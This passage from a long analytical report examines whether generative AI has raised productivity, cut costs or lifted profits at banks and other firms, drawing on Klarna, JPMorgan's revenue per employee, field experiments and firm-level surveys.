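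The two figures cover mostly different people. Outsourcing firms employed most of Klarna's customer-service agents, so most of the work of those 700 was done by people outside its headcount. The fall in Klarna's own staff also had other causes. Klarna dismissed about a tenth of its workforce in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, when investors had turned against unprofitable technology companies. Later it stopped most hiring and let headcount fall as people left. Siemiatkowski credited AI with making that possible, but Klarna needed to cut its losses and might have frozen hiring anyway.

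In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again, to work from home on flexible terms, so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna did not restore the old number of jobs when it later hired people to improve service, though many reports treated the hiring as proof that replacing staff with AI had failed. Its headcount kept falling, to below 3,000 by late 2025, and by then the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The saving was probably real but smaller than Klarna first suggested, because the original figure left out the cost of worse service and of the later hiring.

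Both companies used much weaker AI than banks can buy in late 2026, so their difficulties are weak evidence of how many calls a current system could handle. But a company could make the same counting errors with any system. Commonwealth Bank counted jobs as unnecessary before it checked the workload, and Klarna counted chats as handled before it knew how satisfied customers were.

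## Whether time saved by AI becomes more output or lower cost

Commonwealth Bank and Klarna both treated a gain on one task, answering customers, as a saving for the whole company. Researchers who measure AI's effects at work find that the gain can be large on a single task but is usually smaller over a worker's week, and has so far been very small in the results of most firms.

### Gains on a single task

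Customer service is a good place to measure a gain because agents work through a queue and the company records every chat. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents who handled support for a large American seller of business software. The company gave them an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

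Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. They finished each chat faster, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled agents gained 30%. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little.

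At that rate, agents can handle the same queue in 13% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The company could have used the time saved to shorten waiting times, or it could have employed fewer agents. We don't know which it did, because the data do not cover wages or total demand for labour. It probably saved some money either way, because fewer new agents quit and fewer customers asked to speak to a manager.

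*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern. The weakest fifth of agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the best fifth. The weakest agents' average customer rating rose from 2.2 to 3.0, while the best agents' fell slightly, from 4.0 to 3.8. Some of that convergence could have happened without AI, because people tend to do better after a bad spell.

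The closest thing to a trial inside a bank took place at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared 335 programmers who received an AI coding tool in September 2023 with 884 who had not heard of it. Those with the tool produced about 55% more lines of code, but the tool wrote only about a third of the extra lines. The researchers think the rest came from time the tool saved, though they did not measure that time directly.

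Only programmers with a year's experience or less showed a statistically significant gain. The most experienced made about half as many requests to the tool as the newest. (One sentence in the paper gives the increase to the programmers without the tool, but this contradicts its other results and is probably a slip.)

The Ant result is weaker evidence than the customer-service one. All the programmers with the tool worked in two departments, so a deadline in either could have raised their output. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since a better programmer may need fewer lines to solve the same problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports a better-designed study, in which randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company received an early code-completion tool. Among the 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26%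 more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%.

### What Danish workers did with the time

People spend only part of their week on tasks that AI speeds up, so the gain over a whole job is smaller than the gain on those tasks. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including financial adviser, accountant, customer-support specialist and software developer.

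An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the average time saved at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. But where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots did not change pay or recorded hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and did the same for workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. All the estimates were close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day saw no change in earnings.

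This is less conclusive about staffing than it sounds, because workers saved so little time. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one, compared with 93% in workplaces that offered encouragement, an in-house chatbot and training. If each of these people saved 3% of their time, the saving would be 1.2% of all hours in the first group and 2.8% in the second. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is smaller than the 2% change that the study can rule out. Employers could therefore have cut staffing by every hour saved without the study reliably detecting it, although estimates so close to zero make that unlikely.

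The study also cannot show whether firms produced more, because its revenue data end in 2022. When asked how they used the time they saved, 85% of chatbot users said they did other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks (they could choose more than one answer). Most of the saved time therefore went to work, which may or may not have produced something the employer could sell.

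### JPMorgan's four hours

In February 2026, Wells Fargo analyst Mike Mayo asked Jamie Dimon how investors could tell whether JPMorgan was spending its technology budget wisely. Mayo suggested revenue per employee, but Dimon did not offer a measure. He said that 150,000 people at the bank used its language-model platform every week and "think they're saving four hours" a day each, which would be half a working day. JPMorgan corrected this to four hours a week in its transcript.

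*150,000 people × 4 hours = 600,000 hours a week = 15,000 full-time jobs*

That is nearly 5% of the bank's workforce. At the average cost of a US bank employee, about $143,000 a year, the time saved would be worth $2.1 billion. But Dimon said the bank doesn't see the time as reduced headcount, and JPMorgan's workforce kept growing in the following months. The bank also leaves the four hours out of its estimates of net present value, which is what a project should earn over its life in today's money. Dimon called some benefits of generative AI "too vague" to count. JPMorgan does make such estimates for other AI projects, which bring in revenue, avoid costs or reduce fraud.

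The bank has good reason to be cautious, because the four hours are the users' own estimate. They amount to 10% of a 40-hour week, more than three times the Danish average. JPMorgan's staff may well have saved more than the Danes, because they had newer tools and the figure covers only people who use them every week. But Humlum and Vestergaard cite research in which workers overestimated what they gained from AI, including a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers who took 19% longer when they used it.

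Even if the estimate is right, the saved hours may already be in the accounts as extra output. An adviser who uses four saved hours to win a client raises revenue, but the bank cannot distinguish that client from those the adviser would have won anyway. A saving of $2.1 billion would also be easy to miss, since it is about 2% of JPMorgan's yearly operating costs and costs are growing by 15% a year.

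### Why saved hours fail to reach the accounts

When time savings are spread across many small teams, a bank can cut jobs only if it rearranges the work. Saving four hours a week per person frees only 0.8 of a job in a team of eight. A bank with thousands of such teams could save time equal to 15,000 jobs and still be unable to remove any positions without moving work between teams. In a call centre where 1,000 agents answer the same queue, however, a 13% saving frees 130 jobs, and managers can see it in the figures. This may be one reason why banks have cut operations staff while adding advisers.

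Someone has to check what the AI produces. Ant's programmers accepted only 15% to 20% of the tool's suggestions, so they read at least five for each one they used. In Denmark, 35% of the new tasks that chatbots created involved reviewing AI output or making sure that AI was used ethically and within the rules. Another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing policies for its use. Some of this work fell on people who didn't use chatbots, such as teachers who had to work out which homework a chatbot had written.

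The best evidence on checking comes from a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, up to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling may have had other causes.

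Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to check. The company increasingly used AI for reviews, and human reviewers more often approved changes without comment. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests the lighter checking did no obvious harm, at least in the months He and colleagues observed. Elsewhere, slow reviews have cancelled part of the gain. One programmer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) could write five pull requests a day, but said that dealing with comments and repeated tests "holds me back".

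This company was an unusually good place to try AI. It put no limit on staff's use of the tools, and most of the gain came in projects started since 2022, with hardly any in older code. Large banks have a lot of old code, so they will probably gain less.

Speeding up one step of a job speeds up the whole job only until a slower step holds it back. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of changes developers saved by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that write code in conversation with the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

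Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly extra code substitutes for human work such as deciding what to build and testing it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, no amount of extra code makes up for a shortage of human work, and higher values mean that it does so more easily. The estimate here is 0.25. We can put that value into the standard formula, give code and human work equal weight, and keep the amount of human work fixed:

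*finished output = ((code⁻³ + 1) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)*

Code and output both start at 1.

| Increase in code written | Increase in finished output |
|---|---|
| 40% | 14% |
| 140% | 23% |
| 180% | 24% |
| 900% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

The equal weights are an assumption, but the result for 180% is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured. In this example, a better coding tool adds almost nothing once developers write more than twice as much code. Further gains have to come from speeding up the human work, which AI may also become able to do.

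**Approval rules.** Banks can't remove every slow step, because regulators and customers hold them responsible for their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. That share has probably grown since. Sisodia argues that a bank can let AI act alone when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect and reverse, but needs a person to approve decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Notes from a client meeting could therefore go straight into the records, while a large loan would still need a credit officer's signature.

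Suppose an analyst takes six hours to write the memo for a loan and a credit officer takes two hours to approve it. If AI cuts the analyst's part to two hours, the work on each loan falls from eight hours to four. But the officers can't approve any more loans than before. The bank can save money by employing fewer analysts, or it can hire more officers and lend more. If it does neither, the analysts have time to spare. A bottleneck like this makes lower costs more likely. Extra output is more likely when AI saves each employee a few minutes here and there, because those minutes are hard to turn into job cuts.

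Demirer and colleagues also found that developers released moderately more new apps on four large marketplaces, but people didn't spend more time using apps in total. Banks could likewise produce more without earning more. If every investment bank uses AI to prepare twice as many pitches, companies will not do twice as many mergers. Each bank may still need the tools to avoid losing business to the others, but the industry's revenue would hardly change.

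### What reaches the whole firm

Most executives see little effect from AI on their firms so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. On average, they thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% in total.

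That average is imprecise because executives chose from broad bands, and the researchers counted any small increase as 2.5% and any large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might reasonably have answered "no impact". But even if every firm that gave that answer had gained 0.5%, the average would still be below 1%, far less than the gains on single tasks.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives at US firms in late 2025. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get the change in revenue per worker. By this measure, AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by 0.6% across all industries and 0.8% in finance. Finance firms expected a gain of more than 2% in 2026.

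When Baslandze and colleagues asked the same executives directly about output per worker, the executives put the gain for 2025 at nearly 2%, about three times what their answers on revenue and employment implied. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging because staff are still learning to use the tools and better products take time to sell. But the executives may have overestimated the gain, as individual workers do, or some of the extra output may never sell. Results for 2026 should help to show which explanation is right. If revenue is only delayed, revenue per worker should rise by about as much as the executives said output already had.

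In this survey, the gains from AI seem to come from selling more. Firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers reported larger increases in revenue per worker in 2025, by about 0.8 percentage points for each aim. Firms that used it to cut labour costs reported no clear increase. This is only a correlation between answers that one person at each firm gave to different questions, but it supports the view that firms have so far gained more from extra output than from smaller payrolls.

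*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It covers more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the US. Firms that adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and left employment unchanged, which means output grew. Medium and large firms gained the most.

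The 4% is hard to reconcile with the 0.29% in the executives' survey. Part of the gap arises because Yotzov and colleagues included firms that don't use AI, but leaving those out would raise their average only to about 0.4%. The 4% could also be too high. If an industry was booming on both sides of the Atlantic, its American firms might have bought more AI while its European firms became more productive for other reasons. The method would then count those productivity gains as an effect of AI.

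The researchers also attribute the 4% productivity gain to firms having more equipment, software and other capital per worker. Firms have to pay for that capital, so profits may have risen less than productivity.

### Results from before capable agents

Several of the results that show little or no effect come from older AI tools. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers used chatbots to draft text or answer questions. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, and Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a large advance in AI agents, came out only in November 2025. Neither study measures the effects of the systems of late 2026, which staff can use to hand over a task that takes a day.

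The newer evidence comes mostly from programming and shows larger gains. The 30% rise in finished software is much smaller than the rise in code, but far larger than anything in the Danish records or the executives' answers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' gains did not clearly jump after any of three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026. They grew as developers became more experienced with the tools, so a bank that buys the latest model may wait many months for the full benefit.

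Newer payroll data also show changes that the Danish study could not have detected. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, though other causes may have contributed.

AI agents could reduce some of the losses between time saved on a task and gains for the firm. An agent that completes a whole task frees a larger block of time than a tool that saves a few minutes on each email, and AI can already do much of the checking, as the software company's reviews show. Approval rules will probably change more slowly. AI wouldn't fix a shortage of customers, even if it did all the work perfectly.

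Yotzov and colleagues found that executives across the four countries expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. They therefore expected the gain to come roughly equally from producing more and employing fewer people. UK executives expected a larger gain of 1.9%, with nearly three-quarters of it coming from a 1.4% fall in employment. They expected about two-thirds of that fall to come from hiring less.

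Finance is one of the industries where executives expect the most cuts. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the executives' answers to match the US economy and estimated that AI would remove about 111,000 finance jobs in 2026, or 22% of the losses expected across all industries. These expectations can change quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to lower employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a drop almost twice as large.

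## What revenue per employee does and does not show

In February 2026, Mike Mayo suggested revenue per employee as JPMorgan's scorecard for AI and asked whether it should rise by 10%, 20% or 30%, according to the bank's transcript. By the second quarter, revenue per employee was 26% higher than a year earlier, but most of that rise had little to do with how much work each employee did.

### Price and volume

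Revenue per employee is the product of two factors:

*revenue per employee = revenue per unit of business × units of business per employee*

A unit of business can be an account, a loan, a payment or a dollar of deposits. Suppose ten people process 1,000 mortgages a year and the bank earns $2,000 on each, so revenue per employee is $200,000. If new software lets them process 1,200, revenue per employee rises to $240,000. It rises by the same amount if they still process 1,000 but the bank earns $2,400 on each because interest rates have moved. Only units per employee is close to productivity, and even that can rise because the bank has outsourced work or customers now do it themselves.

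Interest rates have a large effect on the first factor. The net interest margin of insured US banks widened by 0.76 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, largely because interest rates rose from near zero. At the 2021 margin, these banks would have earned $170 billion less in 2025, and their revenue per employee would have been about $443,000 instead of $526,000. In JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026), finance chief Jeremy Barnum said he expected lower rates to reduce the bank's net interest income by about $2 billion in 2026. That is about $6,300 per employee.

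Rising share prices raise revenue per employee because banks charge a percentage of the value of the investments they manage. In the year to June 2026, the investments that JPMorgan's retail customers held with the bank grew by 21% and the number of advisers by 6%, so the average adviser looked after 13% more money. Much of that increase probably came from market gains rather than extra clients.

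Revenue per employee also depends on a bank's mix of businesses. When a bank leases out a car, the customer's payments count as revenue and the car's loss of value counts as a cost. JPMorgan's leased cars were worth 39% more in total in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which raised revenue per employee whether or not the leases made much profit.

One-off gains can distort revenue per employee. JPMorgan recorded a $7.9 billion gain on shares in the card network Visa in the second quarter of 2024, according to JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Form 10-K*. The gain added about $25,000 per employee to that quarter's revenue and made the next year's growth look weaker.

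### The largest gains at big banks

TABInsights uses revenue per employee to measure how much more banks can do with their staff. Its best-known examples cover different periods.

| Bank | Period | Revenue per employee | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2011–2021 | $833,300 to $1.35 million (+62%) | +27% |
| DBS | 2021–2025 | Up about $122,000 | +21% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2021–2025 | Up about $122,000 | Rose |
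| HSBC | 2011–2025 | +33% | −28% |

JPMorgan's revenue per employee rose by $122,000 in four years, or about 27%, to about $573,000 in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 19% over the same period, so the real gain was about 7%. If JPMorgan's interest margin widened as much as the industry's did, the wider margin alone would more than account for that real gain.

Goldman made its gain before generative AI came into wide use. Its revenue per employee grew by an average of $52,140 a year from 2011 to 2021, the most of any bank in TABInsights' *Top 10 banks in revenue gain per full-time employee*. It then dropped out of the top ten for 2021 to 2025, so its yearly gain must have been below the tenth bank's $12,576. That adds up to less than 4% over four years, which is a fall after inflation. The slowdown is more likely to come from 2021 having been an exceptionally good year for deals than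 from staff becoming less capable just as better tools arrived. Such a good year makes growth up to 2021 look strong and growth since then look weak.

Only two of the ten banks that led from 2011 to 2021, JPMorgan and Bank of America, were still in the top ten after 2021. All five Chinese banks dropped out, and every bank on the new list is from North America, Europe or Singapore. Changes in interest rates would produce the same pattern, because rates rose in those places after 2021 and fell in China. The yuan also lost value against the dollar, which lowers Chinese banks' figures when TABInsights converts them.

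HSBC's 33% gain in revenue per employee is weaker evidence for cutting staff than it looks. The bank had 28% fewer employees, so its total revenue must have fallen by about 4% in 14 years (0.72 × 1.33 = 0.96). US consumer prices rose by more than 40% in that time, so revenue per employee also fell in real terms.

Exchange rates may have made HSBC's staff look less productive than they were. The bank reports in dollars but does a lot of business in Britain, and the pound fell from about $1.60 in 2011 to about $1.32 in 2025. If a London employee brought in £100,000 in both years, HSBC would have reported about $160,000 in 2011 and $132,000 in 2025.

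### JPMorgan's second quarter of 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, JPMorgan Chase made $4.6 billion on its Visa shares and $1.0 billion on certain other equity investments. The table first removes these gains, then holds the types of revenue that depend most on busy or rising markets at their 2025 level. All figures are for one quarter and use the number of employees at the end of June.

| JPMorgan, revenue per employee | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
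|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $141,600 | $178,900 | +26% |
| Without gains on Visa and other equity investments | $141,600 | $161,300 | +14% |
| Also with trading revenue and deal fees at their 2025 level | $141,600 | $149,200 | +5% |
| Also with investment-management fees at their 2025 level | $141,600 | $146,500 | +3% |

The gains on shares account for nearly half of the rise. Without them, revenue grew by $6.8 billion. Trading contributed $3.1 billion of that and fees for arranging mergers and share and bond sales contributed $0.8 billion, or 57% together. Revenue from equity trading grew by 86%.

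The last row shows a rise of about 3.5%. US inflation was also 3.5% at the time, according to *‘Close to as good as it gets’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so there was almost no rise in real terms.

This method probably understates what the staff contributed, because it attributes none of the growth in trading and deal fees to better work, new clients or AI tools, though some of it may have come from them. JPMorgan credits "strong trading performance" as well as busy clients. But other banks' results suggest that market conditions caused much of the growth. Goldman, with different staff and AI systems, increased its revenue by 39% in the same quarter. Dimon told analysts that conditions were "getting close to as good as it gets".

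JPMorgan also raised the shareholders' capital it allots to its commercial and investment bank by 17%, from $149.5 billion to $175 billion. With more capital, traders can take larger positions and bring in more revenue without being more productive, but shareholders will want a return on the extra capital.

Revenue per employee fell back in the next quarter. JPMorgan's revenue dropped to about $50.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026). With the same number of staff as in June, that would be about $156,600 per employee, roughly an eighth less than in the second quarter. Revenue fell mostly because the bank did not have another gain on Visa. Bond trading was also disappointing, and the bank lost $658 million on its investment securities. Neither this fall nor the earlier 26% rise is proof of whether AI was working.

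### Counting customers and accounts instead

JPMorgan's retail bank is a better place to look for productivity because it earns little from trading and had none of the large one-off gains. Its revenue per employee rose 6.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. JPMorgan publishes enough figures to split that rise into price and volume, but the result depends on how volume is measured.

| Unit of business | Units per employee | Revenue per unit |
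|---|---|---|
| Dollar of deposits | +2.7% | +4.1% |
| Customer active online or by phone | +4.4% | +2.4% |
| Dollar of card spending | +9.3% | −2.2% |

In each row the two changes multiply to give the same 6.9%. For customers, for example, 1.044 × 1.024 = 1.069.

None of these units is ideal. Card spending and deposits grow with inflation even if customers do nothing new, and a customer of 20 years counts as an extra active customer when she starts using the bank's app. Customers per employee is still probably the best of the three, and its 4.4% growth is a more believable upper limit for the retail bank's productivity gain than the whole bank's 26%.

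Even so, the retail bank's efficiency ratio, the usual measure of efficiency, worsened from 52% to 55%. Its operating costs rose by 13%, mainly because it spent more on marketing, technology, leased cars, and pay for advisers and bankers. Its profit before loan losses and tax grew by only 2%. As in the earlier example of a bank that cuts staff and hires a contractor, revenue per employee can rise while higher costs offset most or all of the benefit.

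Barnum told investors in February 2026 that the retail bank had 6% more accounts per operations employee than a year earlier. This is the bank's closest measure to productivity, and interest rates and share prices don't directly affect it. But it covers only operations, where a bank would expect automation to save the most work.

A 6% rise in accounts per operations employee doesn't require much growth in accounts. Operations roles across JPMorgan fell by 4%. If they fell by the same amount in the retail bank, accounts needed to grow by only about 2% (1.02 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.06). Barnum also described a policy of "living within our means", under which managers were not supposed to hire automatically whenever a problem came up. Some of the 6% may therefore come from tighter hiring, with each person doing more work. Barnum did not say how much came from AI.

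The number of accounts is also an imperfect measure of work. An unused account requires almost no work, while a disputed payment can take hours to resolve. If customers have simpler problems, or if the bank responds more slowly, accounts per employee can rise without anyone working more efficiently.

### AI and revenue per employee at S&P 500 firms

If AI raised revenue per employee quickly, firms that use it more should see faster growth in the measure. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for this link at 510 large US-listed companies from 2016 to 2025. They collected the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report to US regulators and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score the company's use of AI in that year:

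- **1:** no sign that the company uses AI
- **2:** exploring AI or making early preparations
- **3:** using AI in specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial results
- **4:** using AI at full scale and expecting it to cut costs or bring in revenue
- **5:** AI is central to the company's strategy and built into its operations

In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Banks were mostly in the middle, with about 85% scoring 3, about 8% scoring 4 and none scoring 5.

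The law forbids misleading statements in these reports, so they should contain less hype than speeches or press releases. Averaged by industry, the scores also agree fairly well with a US Census Bureau survey of AI use, with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a single company's score can be unreliable because it depends on what the company chose to write. Apple scored 1 every year, and Bank of America scored 3 in 2022, 2 in 2023 and 3 again in 2024, although the bank is unlikely to have gone back to merely exploring AI in 2023.

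Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time, after allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. They conclude that AI use has no significant link with revenue per employee, but their detailed results show a drop at some scores. Outside the technology industry, companies had about 4% lower revenue per employee when they scored 2 or 3 than when they scored 1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most banks scored 3 in 2025. Scores of 4 and 5 showed no clear difference from a score of 1.

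The estimate for the heaviest users is close to zero, but it is imprecise because few companies outside technology scored 5. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 7% loss to an 8% gain. An 8% gain would be large, so a useful effect remains possible.

After the same adjustments, these companies also employed about 22% more people when they scored 5 than when they scored 1. Since revenue per employee didn't change, their revenue must have grown by about as much. A company that uses AI to expand and hires people to serve its new customers could therefore do very well without raising its revenue per employee. Yu and colleagues think the more likely explanation for the difference in headcount is that larger companies adopt AI sooner, not that AI makes companies hire.

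Yu and colleagues give a similar warning about revenue per employee. Outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive, so low revenue per employee could lead to AI use rather than result from it. Comparing each company with itself over time removes fixed differences between companies, but it doesn't solve this problem. If a retailer buys AI because its sales have fallen, the study will associate AI with weak sales that came first. The bias can also go the other way, because successful companies can more easily afford AI. Yu and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations, not causal effects.

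The data end in 2025, so they miss the systems of late 2026.

### Better measures

Other measures come closer to productivity, but each needs information that banks rarely publish.

| Measure | Advantage | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee without one-offs, at constant interest rates and market levels | Removes the largest price effects | Revenue by business, and estimates of how each responds to rates and markets |
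| Accounts, loans or payments per hour worked in one function | Counts work instead of money | Hours by function, including contractors' hours, and checks on errors and waiting times |
| Cost per account or payment | Includes the AI supplier and contractors | A consistent way to divide shared costs such as technology |
| Total factor productivity | Counts all inputs, not just labour | Quantities and prices of output, labour, equipment, software and outside services |

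JPMorgan's retail bank looks worse when measured by cost per customer than by revenue per employee. Its operating costs per active digital customer rose 7%, from about $135 to $145, in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This measure can also mislead, because the bank pays for marketing and new technology now but may benefit only in later years.

Total factor productivity is output compared with everything a firm uses to produce it:

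*growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − average growth in inputs, weighted by their share of costs*

If a bank handles 6% more business with 4% fewer staff, but uses 10% more software, equipment and outside services, its output per employee rises by about 10%. If labour is half of its costs, its inputs grow by 3% on average (half of −4% plus half of 10%). Output grew by 6%, so total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, rises by about 3%. The other seven points or so of the gain per employee come from using more software, equipment and outside services per employee.

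Yu and colleagues did not attempt this calculation because it needs much richer data and stronger assumptions. It is especially hard for a bank because economists have to decide how much output a current account or a loan guarantee represents, and whether a bank that spent 10% more on software got more software or only paid higher prices. Even a good estimate would not show how much of the 3% came from AI.

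## Whether firms that adopt AI earn higher profits

Profit is a better test of AI than revenue per employee because it accounts for costs, but successful firms are more likely to adopt AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched OpenAI's customer records with the accounts of US listed companies. The buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, were larger and more valuable than other companies and put more of their resources into research. If these buyers also earn higher profits, they may have done so before they bought AI.

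### Growth from new products

The best-known study of AI and company growth is *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024). It tracked US listed companies from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI, and measured their investment in AI by the share of employees whose CVs showed AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in that measure was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value over the eight years. The pattern held in finance as well as in manufacturing and retail.

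AI helped these companies grow by selling new products. They registered more trademarks and product patents, but the number of patents for cheaper ways of working did not rise. Sales and employment rose by almost the same percentage, so sales per worker did not change. Total factor productivity did not change either.

Babina and colleagues had good reasons to think that AI caused some of the growth. The growth began two or three years after the companies invested, and they had not been growing unusually fast before. The researchers also looked at companies that had hired from universities with strong AI research before 2010, when few businesses wanted AI skills. Those companies could later recruit AI specialists more easily, so they invested more in AI, and they grew faster too.

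The AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions, such as which customers would buy a product, and companies needed specialists to build it. A bank can now buy a system that drafts a credit memo or writes software, so studies of the earlier AI are weak evidence of how much money such a system could save. But AI still seems to be linked to growth in newer research. Morse and Nain (2026) found that companies whose inventions build on AI had faster growth in output, profit and employment, and that automation was not the main reason. These companies also needed more capital to grow, so their return on that capital may not have risen.

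### What investors expected

Share prices reflect the future profits investors expect a company to earn. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, using the tasks that make up its employees' jobs. They calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed. It averaged 0.44% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, or about 5% in total. The effect was larger at companies with more data.

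This return is the difference between two groups, so it would be the same whether exposed companies gained 5% or the others lost 5%. Investors had also seen an early chatbot for just a few days and were guessing how useful the technology would become. In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the researchers distinguished a company's exposure to AI from its use of AI and from the economic value it gets. The share-price result measures only exposure and investors' opinion of that value.

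Bank investors do not seem to expect AI to transform profits. Financial institutions returned 30.2% to shareholders in 2025, more than any other industry, according to *Time to Shift Gears?*, a report by the consulting firm BCG (Tripathi, Biffar and colleagues, 2026). But share prices stayed at about the same multiple of earnings, so investors paid more for banks because banks were earning more. In many rich countries, wider interest margins contributed most to the increase in earnings.

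### Profit margins before and after ChatGPT

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) study 13,331 listed firms worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to search firms' calls with analysts for statements that they were using or investing in AI, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector with similar size, growth and margins.

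The table shows how adopters differed from these matched firms, in percentage points. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the write-down of assets.

| | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue growth | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |
| EBITDA margin | −0.4 (could be chance) | +2.2 (borderline) |

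Before ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI had slower revenue growth and did not save on staff. Since then, they have hired more slowly, while their revenue has kept up with that of similar firms. This is some of the best evidence that newer AI lets firms produce as much with fewer people.

The evidence on profit is weaker. Adopters' margins were already moving differently from those of the matched firms before they adopted AI, so the 2.2-point gain may have other causes. If a firm announced AI and a restructuring at the same time, the restructuring could explain both the slower hiring and the higher margin. Some firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT are also still in the later data, so part of the improvement may come from more time since adoption rather than better AI.

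Yu and colleagues scored S&P 500 companies' use of AI from 1 to 5 and found a much larger difference in profit. Outside the technology industry, companies' net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when they used AI in specific products or processes (a score of 3) than when they did not use it, and 12.6 points higher when they had built AI into their whole business (a score of 5).

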